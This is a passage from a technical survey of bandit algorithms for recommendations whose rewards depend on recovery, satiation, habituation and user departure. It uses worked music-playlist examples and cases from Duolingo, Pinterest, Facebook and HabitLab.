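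Pike-Burke and Grünewälder model each recovery curve as a draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby waiting times tend to have similar rewards. A play after five rounds of rest therefore also helps the learner estimate the reward after four or six. Treating each of 30 waiting times as a separate arm would multiply the regret bound by $\sqrt{30}$, about 5.5. With the Gaussian process, this factor grows only like the square root of the logarithm of 30, about 1.8. The curves may also fall at some point, as when a viewer loses interest in a series after too long a break.

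Every $d$ rounds, the algorithm estimates the total reward of each possible sequence of $d$ pulls, adds a margin for uncertainty, and plays the sequence with the highest result. Suppose jazz has an estimated reward of 0.70 ± 0.05 now and 0.75 ± 0.10 one round later, and folk has 0.60 ± 0.05 in either round. Jazz followed by folk totals 1.30 ± 0.07, and folk followed by jazz totals 1.35 ± 0.11. The algorithm plays folk first because that order has a higher expected total and a wider margin, since the learner knows less about jazz after a longer rest. The method depends on a suitable prior. A smooth prior would be a poor fit for a listener whose enjoyment jumps suddenly after a week.

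### Learning a playlist with few switches

Cella and Cesa-Bianchi restrict the learner to a simple family of schedules. They assume that all arms lose the same fraction $f(\tau)$ of their fresh reward $\mu_i$ when the learner pulls them again after $\tau$ rounds, until arm $i$ has fully recovered after $d_i$ rounds. A ranking policy cycles through the $m$ arms with the highest fresh rewards, like a playlist on repeat. Its average reward per round is

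$$g(m)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_j(m),$$

and the learner only has to find the best $m$.

Suppose a music service can play three genres, which give rewards of 1, 2/3 and 1/2 when fresh, and half as much if played one or two rounds ago. Playing only the best genre gives an average reward of 0.50 per round, alternating between the top two gives 0.42, and cycling through all three gives 0.72. A learner that tests longer and longer cycles therefore can't stop the first time adding a genre lowers the average, because adding another may raise it above the previous best.

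As in the blocking method of Arora and colleagues, the first rewards after a switch still reflect earlier pulls, so the algorithm ignores the rewards from its first pass through a new playlist and then repeats the playlist many times. Over 10,000 rounds, its stages last about 100, 1,000, 3,200 and 5,600 rounds. At the end of each stage, it drops the playlists that are clearly worse than the best one. With ten arms, it switches playlists only a few dozen times.

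The regret against the best ranking policy is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithms and a term that grows extremely slowly with $T$. This bound assumes the learner already knows the order of the fresh rewards. Learning that order takes an extra phase of roughly $1/\Delta^2$ pulls per arm, ignoring constants and logarithms, or about 100 if neighbouring arms differ by $\Delta=0.1$. A ranking policy also plays all its genres equally often, which is limiting if the listener tires of some genres much faster than others.

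### Tiring during a streak

In the last-switch-dependent bandits of Laforgue and colleagues, an arm's reward can also fall as the arm is pulled several times in a row. The state of each arm counts either its consecutive pulls or its rounds of rest.

Suppose a jazz track gives a reward of 1.0 after at least two rounds of rest, 0.75 after one round of rest or as the second jazz track in a row, and 0.2 from the third in a row onward. Folk always gives 0.5. The best cycle is two jazz tracks followed by two folk tracks, which averages 0.69. Playing one jazz track and then two folk tracks averages 0.67. The greedy policy plays one folk track after every two jazz tracks and also averages 0.67. A model based only on $\tau$ would have to predict the same reward for the second jazz track in a row as for the third, so it could not represent the drop in reward that makes it best to stop after two.

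Laforgue and colleagues show that, with $K$ arms, repeating some cycle of $d$ rounds gives an average reward within $(K+2)/d$ of the best possible. With ten arms and a cycle of 120 rounds, the loss is at most 0.1 per round. Their learner estimates rewards from repeated blocks and ignores the first pull of each arm in a block, because the reward from that pull still depends on the previous block. Its regret against the best sequence over $T$ rounds is of order $KT^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. With ten arms, this expression comes to 1 per round over 10,000 rounds and about 0.32 per round over a million. The guarantee holds even if rewards rise and fall with the length of the rest, as seasonal tastes might, but the learner has to solve an NP-hard problem to choose each block.

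In *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions*, Foussoul, Goyal and colleagues (2023) exclude seasonal effects to make planning efficient. They assume that more rest never lowers an arm's reward, that a longer streak never raises it, and that a rested arm's reward is at least as high as that of an arm in the middle of a streak. Their linear program chooses among patterns such as "rest for two rounds, then play twice", whereas the program for recharging arms chooses among single gaps between plays. With one pull per round, the resulting algorithm has almost the same 63% guarantee as the one for recharging arms. A designer can therefore account for tiring during a streak with almost no loss in the worst-case guarantee, but has more rewards to estimate.

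The state still loses the length of a streak as soon as the streak ends. After one folk track, a listener who had just heard ten jazz tracks in a row is in the same state as one who had heard a single jazz track. To keep the effect of a long streak through a short break, a model needs a satiation stock that depends on the whole past.

### Duolingo's practice reminders

The language-learning app Duolingo has used a model of recovery at scale to choose message templates for its daily practice reminders. Yancey and Settles (2020) describe the system in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*. The arms are the templates, which are "sleeping" because some suit only certain learners or days, and "recovering" because a template temporarily loses some of its effect after a learner has seen it.

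Duolingo's *Hi its Duo the AI behind the meme* explains that the team first analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. The reward was whether the learner completed a lesson, and the Duolingo data release records whether this happened within two hours. Learners with long streaks often practise whatever message they get, so raw success rates would have made templates meant for them look more effective than they were. The team therefore compared each template only with others sent to the same type of learner. They also confirmed that templates worked better when new to the learner.

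The system lowers a template's score if the learner has seen it recently. The penalty has the form

$$\text{score}_i-\gamma\,2^{-\delta_i/h},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the number of days since the learner last saw template $i$, $\gamma$ is the penalty right after a showing, and $h$ is the time in which it halves. With $h=10$, for example, an eighth of the penalty would remain after 30 days. The shape comes from the forgetting curve that Duolingo also uses for vocabulary, so the team borrowed it and did not have to estimate a separate recovery curve for each template.

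In a live experiment against what Yancey and Settles call a strong baseline, the system raised the number of daily active users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%. The system also learned which templates work best for each language, so these gains can't be attributed to spacing out repeats alone.

A penalty equal to the current loss of effect also leads to greedy choices. In the example of arms A and B, repeating A lowers its reward by 0.4 but its Whittle index by 0.8, and only the larger penalty makes the service alternate. The difference probably matters less for Duolingo than for a service with two arms, because a large pool usually contains another template that is nearly as good.

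Social media platforms use similar penalties. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes adjustable "soft" penalties that make notifications less repetitive. Meta reports that the framework significantly reduced the number of daily notifications and raised the share that people clicked. A higher click rate is weaker evidence than Duolingo's count of active users, because the rate also rises if the platform stops sending the notifications people were least likely to click.

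## Handling satiation that builds with use and fades over time

A stock of satiation, which each pull raises and time erodes, keeps the effect of a long streak through a short break. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, built a bandit model on such a stock. If $x_{i,t}$ is 1 when the service pulls arm $i$ in round $t$ and 0 otherwise, the arm's satiation $s_{i,t}$ and reward are

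$$s_{i,t+1}=\rho_i\,(s_{i,t}+x_{i,t})+\varepsilon_{i,t},\qquad \text{reward}=\mu_i-\lambda_i\,s_{i,t}.$$

The retention factor $\rho_i \in [0, 1)$ is the share of satiation that remains one round later. The fresh reward is $\mu_i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the listener's sensitivity to satiation. The noise $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is normal with mean zero and represents everything else that affects satiation, such as jazz the listener hears in a café. Satiation is zero until the first pull.

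Suppose jazz has $\rho=0.5$, $\mu=1$ and $\lambda=0.3$, with no noise. On successive pulls, satiation is 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the rewards are 1, 0.85, 0.775 and 0.7375. The rewards approach 0.7 as satiation approaches 1. If the service rests jazz for one round when satiation is near 1, the next reward is about 0.85. One round's rest after a single jazz track gives a reward of 0.925, even though the time since the last pull is the same.

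### When the greedy policy is optimal

Without noise, the total reward of a sequence of pulls $a_1,\dots,a_T$ is

$$\sum_{t}\mu_{a_t}\;-\sum_{r<t,\;a_r=a_t}\lambda_{a_t}\,\rho_{a_t}^{\,t-r}.$$

Every pair of plays of the same arm incurs a penalty that shrinks as the plays get further apart. The penalty for two jazz tracks is 0.15 if they are in adjacent rounds and 0.075 if they are two rounds apart.

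If all arms have the same three parameters, the first sum is the same for every sequence, so only the spacing of plays affects the total reward. The greedy policy then rotates through the arms, and Leqi and colleagues prove that this is optimal for every horizon. With three genres that all have jazz's parameters, rotating gives about 0.96 per play in the long run, compared with 0.7 for repeating one genre. The service can rotate without knowing $\rho$ or $\lambda$.

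The proof starts from the last round in which a plan departs from the greedy policy. The plan plays a more satiated arm in that round and a less satiated one in the next. If their satiation levels are 0.75 and 0.25, satiation reduces the total reward from these two plays by 0.3 × (0.75 + 0.125) ≈ 0.26 in this order and by 0.3 × (0.25 + 0.375) ≈ 0.19 in the reverse order. Swapping the plays also changes both arms' satiation in later rounds, so the proof exchanges the arms' roles in some stretches of the remaining plan to ensure that the swap never reduces later reward.

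The greedy policy can fail when the arms differ. Suppose folk always gives 0.68. Jazz never falls below 0.7, so the greedy policy plays jazz in every round, and its reward falls to about 0.7 per round. Alternating jazz and folk averages (0.9 + 0.68)/2 = 0.79. In the middle of a long run of jazz, replacing one track with folk loses 0.02 in that round but raises the next jazz rewards by 0.15, 0.075 and so on, for a total of 0.3.

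When the arms differ, finding the best sequence requires solving an integer program, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Leqi and colleagues therefore plan only $w$ rounds at a time, starting each block from the satiation levels left by the previous one. Compared with the best full sequence, this loses at most about $\lambda\rho/(1-\rho)^2$ in reward per block, where $\lambda$ and $\rho$ are the highest values among the arms. For $\rho=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.3$, that is 0.6 per block, or 0.06 per round with blocks of ten rounds.

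Slower fading weakens the guarantee. With $\rho=0.9$ and $\lambda=1/30$, the reward of a repeated arm again falls from 1 to 0.7, but the bound is 3 per block. With blocks of ten, that is 0.3 per round, which equals the entire fall in reward, so blocks would have to be much longer for the guarantee to be useful. Short blocks may still do well in practice. In a simulation with five arms and 30 rounds, computing the best full sequence took 1,610 seconds, while plans with blocks of up to 15 rounds took at most two seconds each and collected similar rewards.

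### Explore-Estimate-Plan

If the service doesn't know the parameters, it can use Leqi and colleagues' Explore-Estimate-Plan algorithm, which has three phases:

1. **Explore.** The algorithm pulls the first arm about $T^{2/3}/K$ times in a row, then the second arm, and so on. With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, this means about 46 consecutive plays of each genre.
2. **Estimate.** An arm's first reward reveals $\mu_i$. The algorithm then computes how far each later reward lies below the first. If $y_j$ is this drop at the $j$-th pull, then
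$$y_{j+1}=\rho_i\,y_j+\lambda_i\rho_i+\text{noise}.$$
A linear regression of each drop on the previous one therefore has slope $\rho_i$ and intercept $\lambda_i\rho_i$. For jazz without noise, the drops are 0, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.2625. The slope is 0.5 and the intercept 0.15, so $\lambda=0.15/0.5=0.3$.
3. **Plan.** Every $w$ rounds, the algorithm uses these estimates and its record of past pulls to compute the best next $w$ pulls, and then plays them. It no longer updates the estimates.

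The guarantee bounds lookahead regret, which compares the algorithm with the best sequence fixed at the start of each block of $w$ rounds. For long horizons and $w\le T^{2/3}$, this regret is at most of order $\sqrt K\,T^{2/3}\log T$. With $K=10$ arms and $T=10{,}000$ rounds, $\sqrt K\,T^{2/3}$ is about 1,470, before constants and the logarithm. Lookahead regret excludes the loss from starting a block with more satiation than necessary. Without noise, that loss is again at most 0.6 per block in the jazz example, because satiation fades.

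The exploration phase is a problem for a real music service, since few listeners would play 46 jazz tracks in a row so that it could measure their satiation. Leqi and colleagues also analyse playing the arms in rotation during exploration, which changes the slope from $\rho$ to $\rho^K$. With ten arms and $\rho=0.5$, the slope is about 0.001, so almost no satiation is left to measure.

The estimation phase also assumes that noise affects only satiation, so the pulled arm's satiation can be computed exactly from its reward. Feedback such as a skip or a thumbs-up is far noisier. An error in the first reward would shift every drop, and errors in later rewards would make the regression underestimate $\rho$.

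The regression needs evenly spaced pulls because its slope and intercept depend on the gap between pulls. The algorithm therefore separates learning from planning, which leads to the $T^{2/3}$ rate. Leqi and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible for their model.

### Weighting recent plays

Leqi and colleagues cite an earlier model by Warlop, Lazaric and Mary (2018), in which the expected reward is a polynomial in a recency-weighted count of plays. For example, suppose a play $\tau$ rounds ago counts as $1/\tau$, and plays more than five rounds ago count as zero. Anna, who heard jazz in rounds 1, 2, 3 and 8, then has a count of $r=0.5$ before round 10. Ben, who heard it in rounds 5 to 8, has a count of 1.28. If the expected reward is $0.6+0.2r-0.2r^2$, jazz has an expected reward of 0.60 for a listener with a count of zero, 0.65 for Anna and 0.53 for Ben.

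A little familiarity thus adds to enjoyment before satiation reduces it, a pattern that rebounding arms can't represent. The reward is also linear in the unknown coefficients, so regression can estimate them from noisy rewards and irregularly spaced plays, without long runs of one genre. However, the designer has to choose the weights and window length in advance, whereas Explore-Estimate-Plan learns the retention factor from data.

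### Habituation and recovery in health trials

Health apps face a similar problem when they send people prompts to stand up or take a walk. People get used to a prompt that arrives too often and may respond again after a break. The ROGUE model ("reducing or gaining unknown efficacy"), which Mintz and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives each prompt a state that changes according to a known rule. The learner has to find out the starting state and a constant $\theta_i$ for each prompt. In the linear version,

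$$v_{i,t+1}=A\,v_{i,t}+B\,x_{i,t}+c,\qquad \text{expected reward}=C\,v_{i,t}+D\,\theta_i.$$

A rebounding arm without noise has this form, with $A=B=\rho$, $c=0$, $C=-\lambda$, $D=1$ and $\theta_i=\mu_i$. The ROGUE model allows many other rules and noisy rewards, but it requires a known rule, so a service has to estimate quantities such as $\rho$ and $\lambda$ from earlier data.

*Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) adapts Thompson sampling to this model. For each arm, the algorithm draws the constant and the current state. After each pull, it updates the pulled arm's distribution with the observed reward and advances every arm's state by one round.

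The regret is provably of order $T^{3/4}$ against an oracle that knows the parameters. The proof treats the oracle's choice as the arm with the highest expected reward in the learner's current state, so the guarantee appears to concern instantaneous regret. In the example of jazz and folk, playing jazz in every round has zero instantaneous regret.

Their main concern is the micro-randomized trial, in which researchers randomize each participant's treatment many times, for example every half hour. Researchers want such a trial to help its participants and also to show which prompts work in general. A bandit algorithm that settles on one prompt collects too little data on the others for a reliable statistical test. Li and colleagues therefore keep the probability of every option, including no prompt, at or above a minimum. If $T$ is the number of decisions per participant and $N$ the number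 of participants, the minimum is

$$p_{\min}=\frac1T\left(\frac{1+A}{1-A}+\frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{N D^2\Delta^2}\right)$$

for $A$ between 0 and 1. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in $\theta$ that the trial should detect, and $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ are normal quantiles set by the tolerated rates of false alarms and missed effects.

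In a trial with three options, 15 participants and 90 decisions per participant, the quantiles for an overall false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80% are 1.96 and 1.28. With $A=0.5$, $\sigma=D=1$ and $\Delta=0.5$, the minimum probability is 0.096, which means about 8.6 expected uses of each option per participant. A longer trial needs the same 8.6 uses, so forced exploration takes up a smaller share of it. With 150 participants, the expected number of uses falls to 3.6. It can't fall below 3, however many people take part, because the researchers also have to estimate each participant's starting state.

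In simulations based on a workplace trial, where prompts encouraged people to stand or move, the versions with a minimum probability reached the required power, unlike those without one, and had lower regret than choosing at random. However, the test compares only the constants $\theta_i$. A prompt with a large constant can still achieve little at the frequency an app's designers want if people habituate to it quickly.

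### Satiation that spreads to similar items

In rebounding bandits, each arm has its own satiation. Leqi and colleagues give the example of a diner who has eaten too often at one pizzeria and probably won't want to go to another one either. Clerici, Laforgue and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *Linear Bandits with Memory*, model such effects by describing every item with a vector of features $a$ and the listener's preferences with an unknown vector $\theta$. Without memory, the expected reward is the inner product $a^\top\theta$. With memory, it is

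$$a_t^\top M_t\,\theta,\qquad M_t=\Big(I+\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_{t-j}\,a_{t-j}^\top\Big)^{b}.$$

The memory matrix $M_t$ depends on the last $m$ actions. Repeated use shrinks rewards if the exponent $b$ is negative, as with rotting arms, and increases them if $b$ is positive, as with rising arms. Setting $b=0$ gives the model without memory. If the items share no features, the reward of item $i$ is $(1+c_{i,t})^b\,\theta_i$, as in the first section, where $c_{i,t}$ is the number of times item $i$ was played in the last $m$ actions.

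With $b=-1$ and feature vectors of length 1, playing item $a$ once lowers the reward of item $x$ by

$$\tfrac12\,(x^\top a)(a^\top\theta).$$

The first factor in brackets measures how similar the two items are, and the second measures how much the listener liked the one she just heard. For example, let jazz be represented as (1, 0), folk as (0, 1) and a blend of the two as (0.8, 0.6), with $\theta=(0.6,\,0.5)$.

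| Previous track | Reward of jazz now | Reward of folk now | Reward of the blend now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Jazz | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Folk | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Blend | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Playing a jazz track makes the blend less enjoyable and leaves folk unchanged, as expected. But playing the blend lowers the reward of jazz slightly more than playing jazz does, even though Clerici and colleagues motivate the model by saying that a mixed track should have the smaller effect. The model also oddly raises the reward of a disliked item, for example from −0.4 to −0.2 after one play, because a negative exponent shrinks rewards of either sign toward zero. A designer should check the fitted model's predictions for mixed and disliked items before using it.

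The greedy policy can have linear regret in this model even if it knows $\theta$, whether $b$ is negative or positive. Clerici and colleagues' algorithm therefore learns a block of $m+L$ actions to play repeatedly. The first $m$ actions set the memory, and the algorithm learns only from the rewards of the other $L$. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, the best such block loses at most $2m/(m+L)$ per round compared with the best sequence, which is 0.1 for $m=5$ and $L=95$. To find a good block, the algorithm keeps a set of plausible values of $\theta$, plays the block with the highest reward under any of them, and updates the set after each block.

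With $d$ features, their regret bound is of order

$$\sqrt d\,(m+1)^{1/2+\max(b,0)}\,T^{3/4},$$

up to logarithms. Longer blocks get closer to the best sequence, but in the original proof they also increased the estimation error in proportion to their length. Ann, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory*, show that this increase came from the proof and not from the algorithm. The original proof treated the actions within a block as if the learner could react to each reward, although it chooses the whole block at once. Treating the block as one decision permits much longer blocks and gives a rate of $\sqrt T$ for the same algorithm.

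Liu and Jia give a still tighter bound, in which memory only adds a term to the regret. The table shows the three bounds for ten features, a memory of five rounds and a negative exponent. The noise level and the limit on the length of $\theta$ are set to 1, and constants and logarithms are left out.

| Analysis | Order of the regret | 10,000 rounds | A million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerici and colleagues | $\sqrt{d(m+1)}\,T^{3/4}$ | 7,700 | 245,000 |
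| Ann and colleagues | $\sqrt{dmT}+d\sqrt T$ | 1,700 | 17,000 |
| Liu and Jia | $d(m+1)+d\sqrt T$ | 1,060 | 10,060 |

Liu and Jia also allow any known memory matrix of limited size, so recent plays can count for more than older ones. Their model covers an approximate version of rebounding bandits in which the noise is in the rewards, the service knows the retention factors, and old plays drop out of memory. Only each arm's fresh reward and sensitivity are then unknown, and the regret grows like $\sqrt T$ instead of $T^{2/3}$. Their guarantees require a known memory rule, while Clerici and colleagues also give a method for choosing $m$ and $b$ from data.

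Both 2026 papers extend the model to rewards such as clicks, where a nonlinear function turns the listener's preference score into a probability. Ann and colleagues' algorithm for this case needs a warm-up phase. Liu and Jia point out that this phase may take up too much of the horizon if the available items don't vary enough in their features. Their own regret bound has no warm-up term. In their tests on artificial data, their algorithm for linear rewards had at least 61% less regret than the alternatives. Their other tests were on caching for language models, so they provide no evidence about satiation in people.

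### When satiation is hidden and its dynamics are unknown

In practice, a service sees neither the satiation itself nor the rule by which it builds and fades. Hwang and colleagues study this case with a hidden state vector $s_t$ and three unknown matrices:

$$s_{t+1}=A s_t+B a_t+\text{noise},\qquad \text{reward}=a_t^\top C s_t+\text{noise}.$$

Since the rewards have their own noise, even a play gives only a rough indication of how tired the listener is. The learner can avoid estimating the hidden state by writing the expected reward directly in terms of past actions:

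$$\sum_{j\ge1}a_t^\top G_j\,a_{t-j},\qquad G_j=C A^{\,j-1}B.$$

If each item has its own coordinate, an entry of $G_j$ is the effect of playing one item $j$ rounds ago on the current reward of the same or another item. In the jazz example, the effects of jazz on itself are −0.15, −0.075 and −0.0375 for the first three values of $j$. Other entries can describe how jazz makes the listener tired of blues or keener on folk. The equations have no term for the fresh reward, but the designer can add one by giving every action an extra constant feature.

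If the state is stable, the effects of past actions shrink geometrically, so the learner can consider only the last $m$ rounds and estimate the entries of $G_1,\dots,G_m$ by linear regression. As in linear bandits with memory, it chooses a block of actions optimistically and updates its estimates after each block. An earlier method for the same model explored at random first and then committed to a plan, with regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Hwang and colleagues reduce this to order $\sqrt T$ because their algorithm keeps learning while it collects rewards. Their algorithm also doesn't have to start by playing the same genre dozens of times.

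A model this general has many parameters to estimate. Ten genres, the extra feature and a memory of five rounds give 11² × 5 = 605. One evening of data from one listener isn't enough to estimate them, so a service would have to pool data from similar listeners or assume that most genres don't affect each other.

The benchmark is the best sequence that someone who knew the matrices could fix in advance, so it can't respond when a listener is unusually tired of jazz tonight. A policy that watches for early skips and changes the upcoming songs could therefore beat the benchmark. Hwang and colleagues' algorithm instead plays each block to the end before it uses the new rewards.

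## Allowing for users who leave

In most of the models so far, a listener who is tired of jazz is still there in the next round, so the service loses only a little reward by playing a disappointing track. If she can cancel her subscription, the service may lose all later rewards too. Its choices then affect how long the interaction lasts. The discount factor in the Gittins index doesn't capture this effect, because it only covers users who leave at the same rate whatever they hear.

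Suppose a user clicks on each recommendation with probability $p$ and, after a round without a click, leaves for good with probability 0.5. In any round she leaves with probability $0.5(1-p)$, so she stays for $1/(0.5(1-p))$ rounds on average. Her expected number of lifetime clicks is

$$\frac{p}{0.5\,(1-p)}.$$

With $p=0.8$ the user stays for ten rounds and clicks 8 times, and with $p=0.6$ the user stays for five rounds and clicks 3 times. The better recommendations get a third more clicks per round but about 2.7 times as many in total.

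In *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022) study a service that meets $T$ users one after another. In this section, $T$ counts users instead of rounds. Each user receives recommendations from $K$ categories until she leaves. When the service recommends category $a$, she clicks with probability $P_a$, and a click gives a reward of 1. If she doesn't click, she leaves with probability $\Lambda_a$.

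If all users have the same probabilities, a user who stays is in the same situation as at the start, so the category that is best now is also best later. It is the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{P_a}{\Lambda_a(1-P_a)}.$$

The category that yields the most clicks per user need not be the one with the highest click probability. Suppose users click on a sensational headline with probability 0.7, but leave with probability 0.8 if they don't click. Showing only sensational headlines then yields 2.9 clicks per user on average. Sober headlines with a click probability of 0.6 yield 5 if users who don't click leave with probability only 0.3.

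To learn the best category, the service shows each user only one category and treats her total clicks as one reward. An upper confidence bound algorithm then chooses the category for the next user. Its regret against the best policy is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier, sublinear policy regret was impossible because one bad choice could put a user off for good, but here the next user starts afresh.

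The algorithm needs wider margins than usual because a user's total clicks have no upper limit. Ben-Porat and colleagues derive the width from a known upper limit on click probabilities, but this width is enough only if every user leaves the first time she doesn't click. In the example with $p=0.8$, where half of users stay after not clicking, the margin would have to be about twice as wide.

### When the service doesn't know the user's type

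The problem is harder when users differ and the service can't tell them apart at first. Suppose 20% of a blog's readers are economics fans, who click on economics articles with probability 0.9 and on sports articles with probability 0.8. The other readers click on economics articles with probability 0.2 and on sports articles with probability 0.6. Every reader leaves after the first article they don't click on.

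Each click is evidence about the reader's type. If $b$ is the probability that she is an economics fan, a click on category $a$ changes it to

$$b'=\frac{b\,P_{a,\text{fan}}}{b\,P_{a,\text{fan}}+(1-b)\,P_{a,\text{other}}}.$$

After one, two and three clicks on sports, $b$ rises from 0.20 to 0.25, 0.31 and 0.37. A click on economics would be much stronger evidence, but most readers would leave instead of clicking. The table shows the expected clicks per reader if the blog starts with sports and then switches permanently to economics.

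| Sports articles before the switch | Economics fans | Other readers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 0.75 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 6.56 | 1.23 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 4.54 | 1.49 | 2.10 |
| Never switches | 4.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

The best policy switches to economics after three sports articles, even though the first economics article then drives away 54% of the remaining readers. Those who click on it are economics fans with probability 0.73, and they will go on to read many more articles. A greedy policy switches only once economics is more likely than sports to get the next click, which happens after ten sports articles.

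Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that when there are two user types and two categories, and users leave the first time they don't click, the best policy switches categories at most once. It never has to switch if both types prefer the same category. It also never has to switch if each category gets more clicks from the type that prefers it, because every click then makes the current category look better. Switching can help only in cases like the blog's, where a click on one category makes it more likely that the reader is of the type that prefers the other.

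This result leaves the algorithm with fewer policies to compare. Few readers stay for long, so it only has to consider switching times up to a limit of order $\ln T$. With a limit of nine articles, it compares 20 candidate policies instead of all 512 possible sequences. Treating each candidate as an arm gives regret of order $\sqrt T\ln T$. For $T = 10{,}000$ users, this is about 920 clicks in total, or 0.09 per user, ignoring constant factors.

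However, the constants are large. If click probabilities are at most 0.8, no policy can earn more than 4 clicks per user, but the algorithm's margin is still about 12 clicks after it tries one candidate on 5,000 of 10,000 users. The benefit of switching can also be tiny. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that fixed categories have linear regret using an example in which switching at the best time gains only about 17 clicks per million users over the better fixed category.

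The paper leaves open how to learn with more than two categories, or when users of different types may stay after a round without a click. In the second case, the service would also learn from missed clicks, so its best plan would no longer be a single sequence.

### Planning when only group preferences are known

A service may know what its audience likes but be unable to identify the current user, for example because of privacy rules. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, assume that the service knows the share of each user type and how likely each type is to like each category. It has to infer the current user's type from her likes, and the session ends at her first dislike. The model allows any number of types and categories, and the aim is to maximise the expected number of likes.

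Since the session continues only after a like, a plan is a sequence of categories. Keinan and Ben-Porat search for the best plan with a branch-and-bound algorithm, which builds sequences step by step and discards beginnings that can't lead to the best plan. The algorithm calculates an upper bound on what each beginning can achieve by treating the user's type as known to the service immediately afterwards, and a lower bound by continuing with the best single category.

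On the blog, a plan that starts with economics can earn at most 2.2 clicks per reader, even if the blog then learns her type. One sports article followed by economics already earns 2.2, so the search can discard every plan that starts with economics.

Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that if all the probabilities of liking a category differ, the best plan settles on one category after finitely many rounds. In simulations with ten categories, uncertainty about the user's type fell roughly exponentially on average. Some of the best plans used one category from the start, while others began with a safe category and later moved to a riskier one, as the blog does. Their algorithm was faster than SARSOP, a general solver for problems with hidden states, when there were many types and few categories, but slower when categories greatly outnumbered types.

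Similar patterns appeared in a test based on MovieLens ratings, which grouped users and films into clusters and converted average ratings into probabilities that a user likes a film. The ratings describe tastes but not departures, so the test doesn't show whether people leave after one film they dislike.

### Evidence from long experiments

People on real platforms often respond to a change by gradually increasing or reducing their use of the service, and a short experiment can miss this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. It lists several experiments in which the early and later results pointed in opposite directions.

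| Change for a group of users | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook ranked posts with fewer measures of quality | After a month, views of posts were up by about 0.4% | After two years, overall activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |
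| Bing made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users gradually came back less often |

A team that stopped the notification experiment after the first weeks would have gone back to sending more notifications. Facebook's analysts, in *Analytics at Meta* (2022), attribute the later rise in use to fewer disruptions, which they say also made users more satisfied. A model in which each bad recommendation may make a user leave for good can't reproduce this pattern, because users who had left could not have started using Facebook more again.

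Most of the experts considered such reversals rare. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data agreed with those based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments. But two months is too short to detect an effect that takes a year to appear. Platforms also tend to stop experiments early if the effects are very large, so the long-running ones are not a random sample.

Effects on how many people return are especially slow to develop. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a change in the ranking of social media posts takes about a month to have half its long-run effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only 15% of it appears in a one-week experiment.

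Platforms therefore often optimise for behaviour that predicts whether people will return. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues describe such a system at Pinterest in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). They looked for behaviour that preceded a lasting rise in activity among people who rarely used the site. Saving images and exploring related ones were good predictors. Light browsing across many topics was a bad sign once they accounted for how many images people had seen, although it had looked like a good one before that adjustment.

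One of the signals chosen for Pinterest's home page was a quickly abandoned image, which counts against similar recommendations. At first, this meant any image that a user opened and left within a second without further action. The average result across all users improved, which hid the fact that less active users had begun to return less often. Shortening the limit to half a second for less active users made the trend positive for both them and more active users. Rewarding recommendations that led to downloads and screenshots later in the session raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. The tests lasted about a month or less, so these gains may still have been changing when the tests ended.

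### Rotating interventions in HabitLab

Rotating arms that recover with rest can maintain their effect, but it may also make people leave. In *Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition*, Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2018) tested this with HabitLab, a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on sites such as Facebook. Its interventions include showing a timer on the page and hiding the news feed. In the first experiment, 217 new users alternated between periods with one fixed intervention per site and periods with a random one on each visit.

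The fixed interventions lost their effect, and time on a site rose by about 25% for each additional day a user had seen the same one. Rotation reduced estimated daily time on a site by 34%, from 146 seconds to 96. But after seven days only 39% of those who started with rotation still used HabitLab, compared with 68% of those who started with a fixed intervention. In a second experiment over ten weeks, more people also left when HabitLab rotated through all its default interventions.

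Part of the 34% may come from the departures. Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge that if rotation drove away mainly people whom the interventions didn't help, the remaining users would spend less time on the sites even without any benefit from rotation.

Even if the whole reduction is real, rotation may save less time in total because more users leave. Suppose a fixed intervention saves each user $s$ seconds a day compared with no intervention, and rotation saves $s+50$. Of 100 people who start with a fixed intervention, 68 remain on day seven and save $68s$ seconds in total. Of 100 who start with rotation, 39 remain and save $39(s+50)$. Rotation saves more in total only if $s$ is below about 67. The experiment had no group without interventions, so $s$ is unknown.

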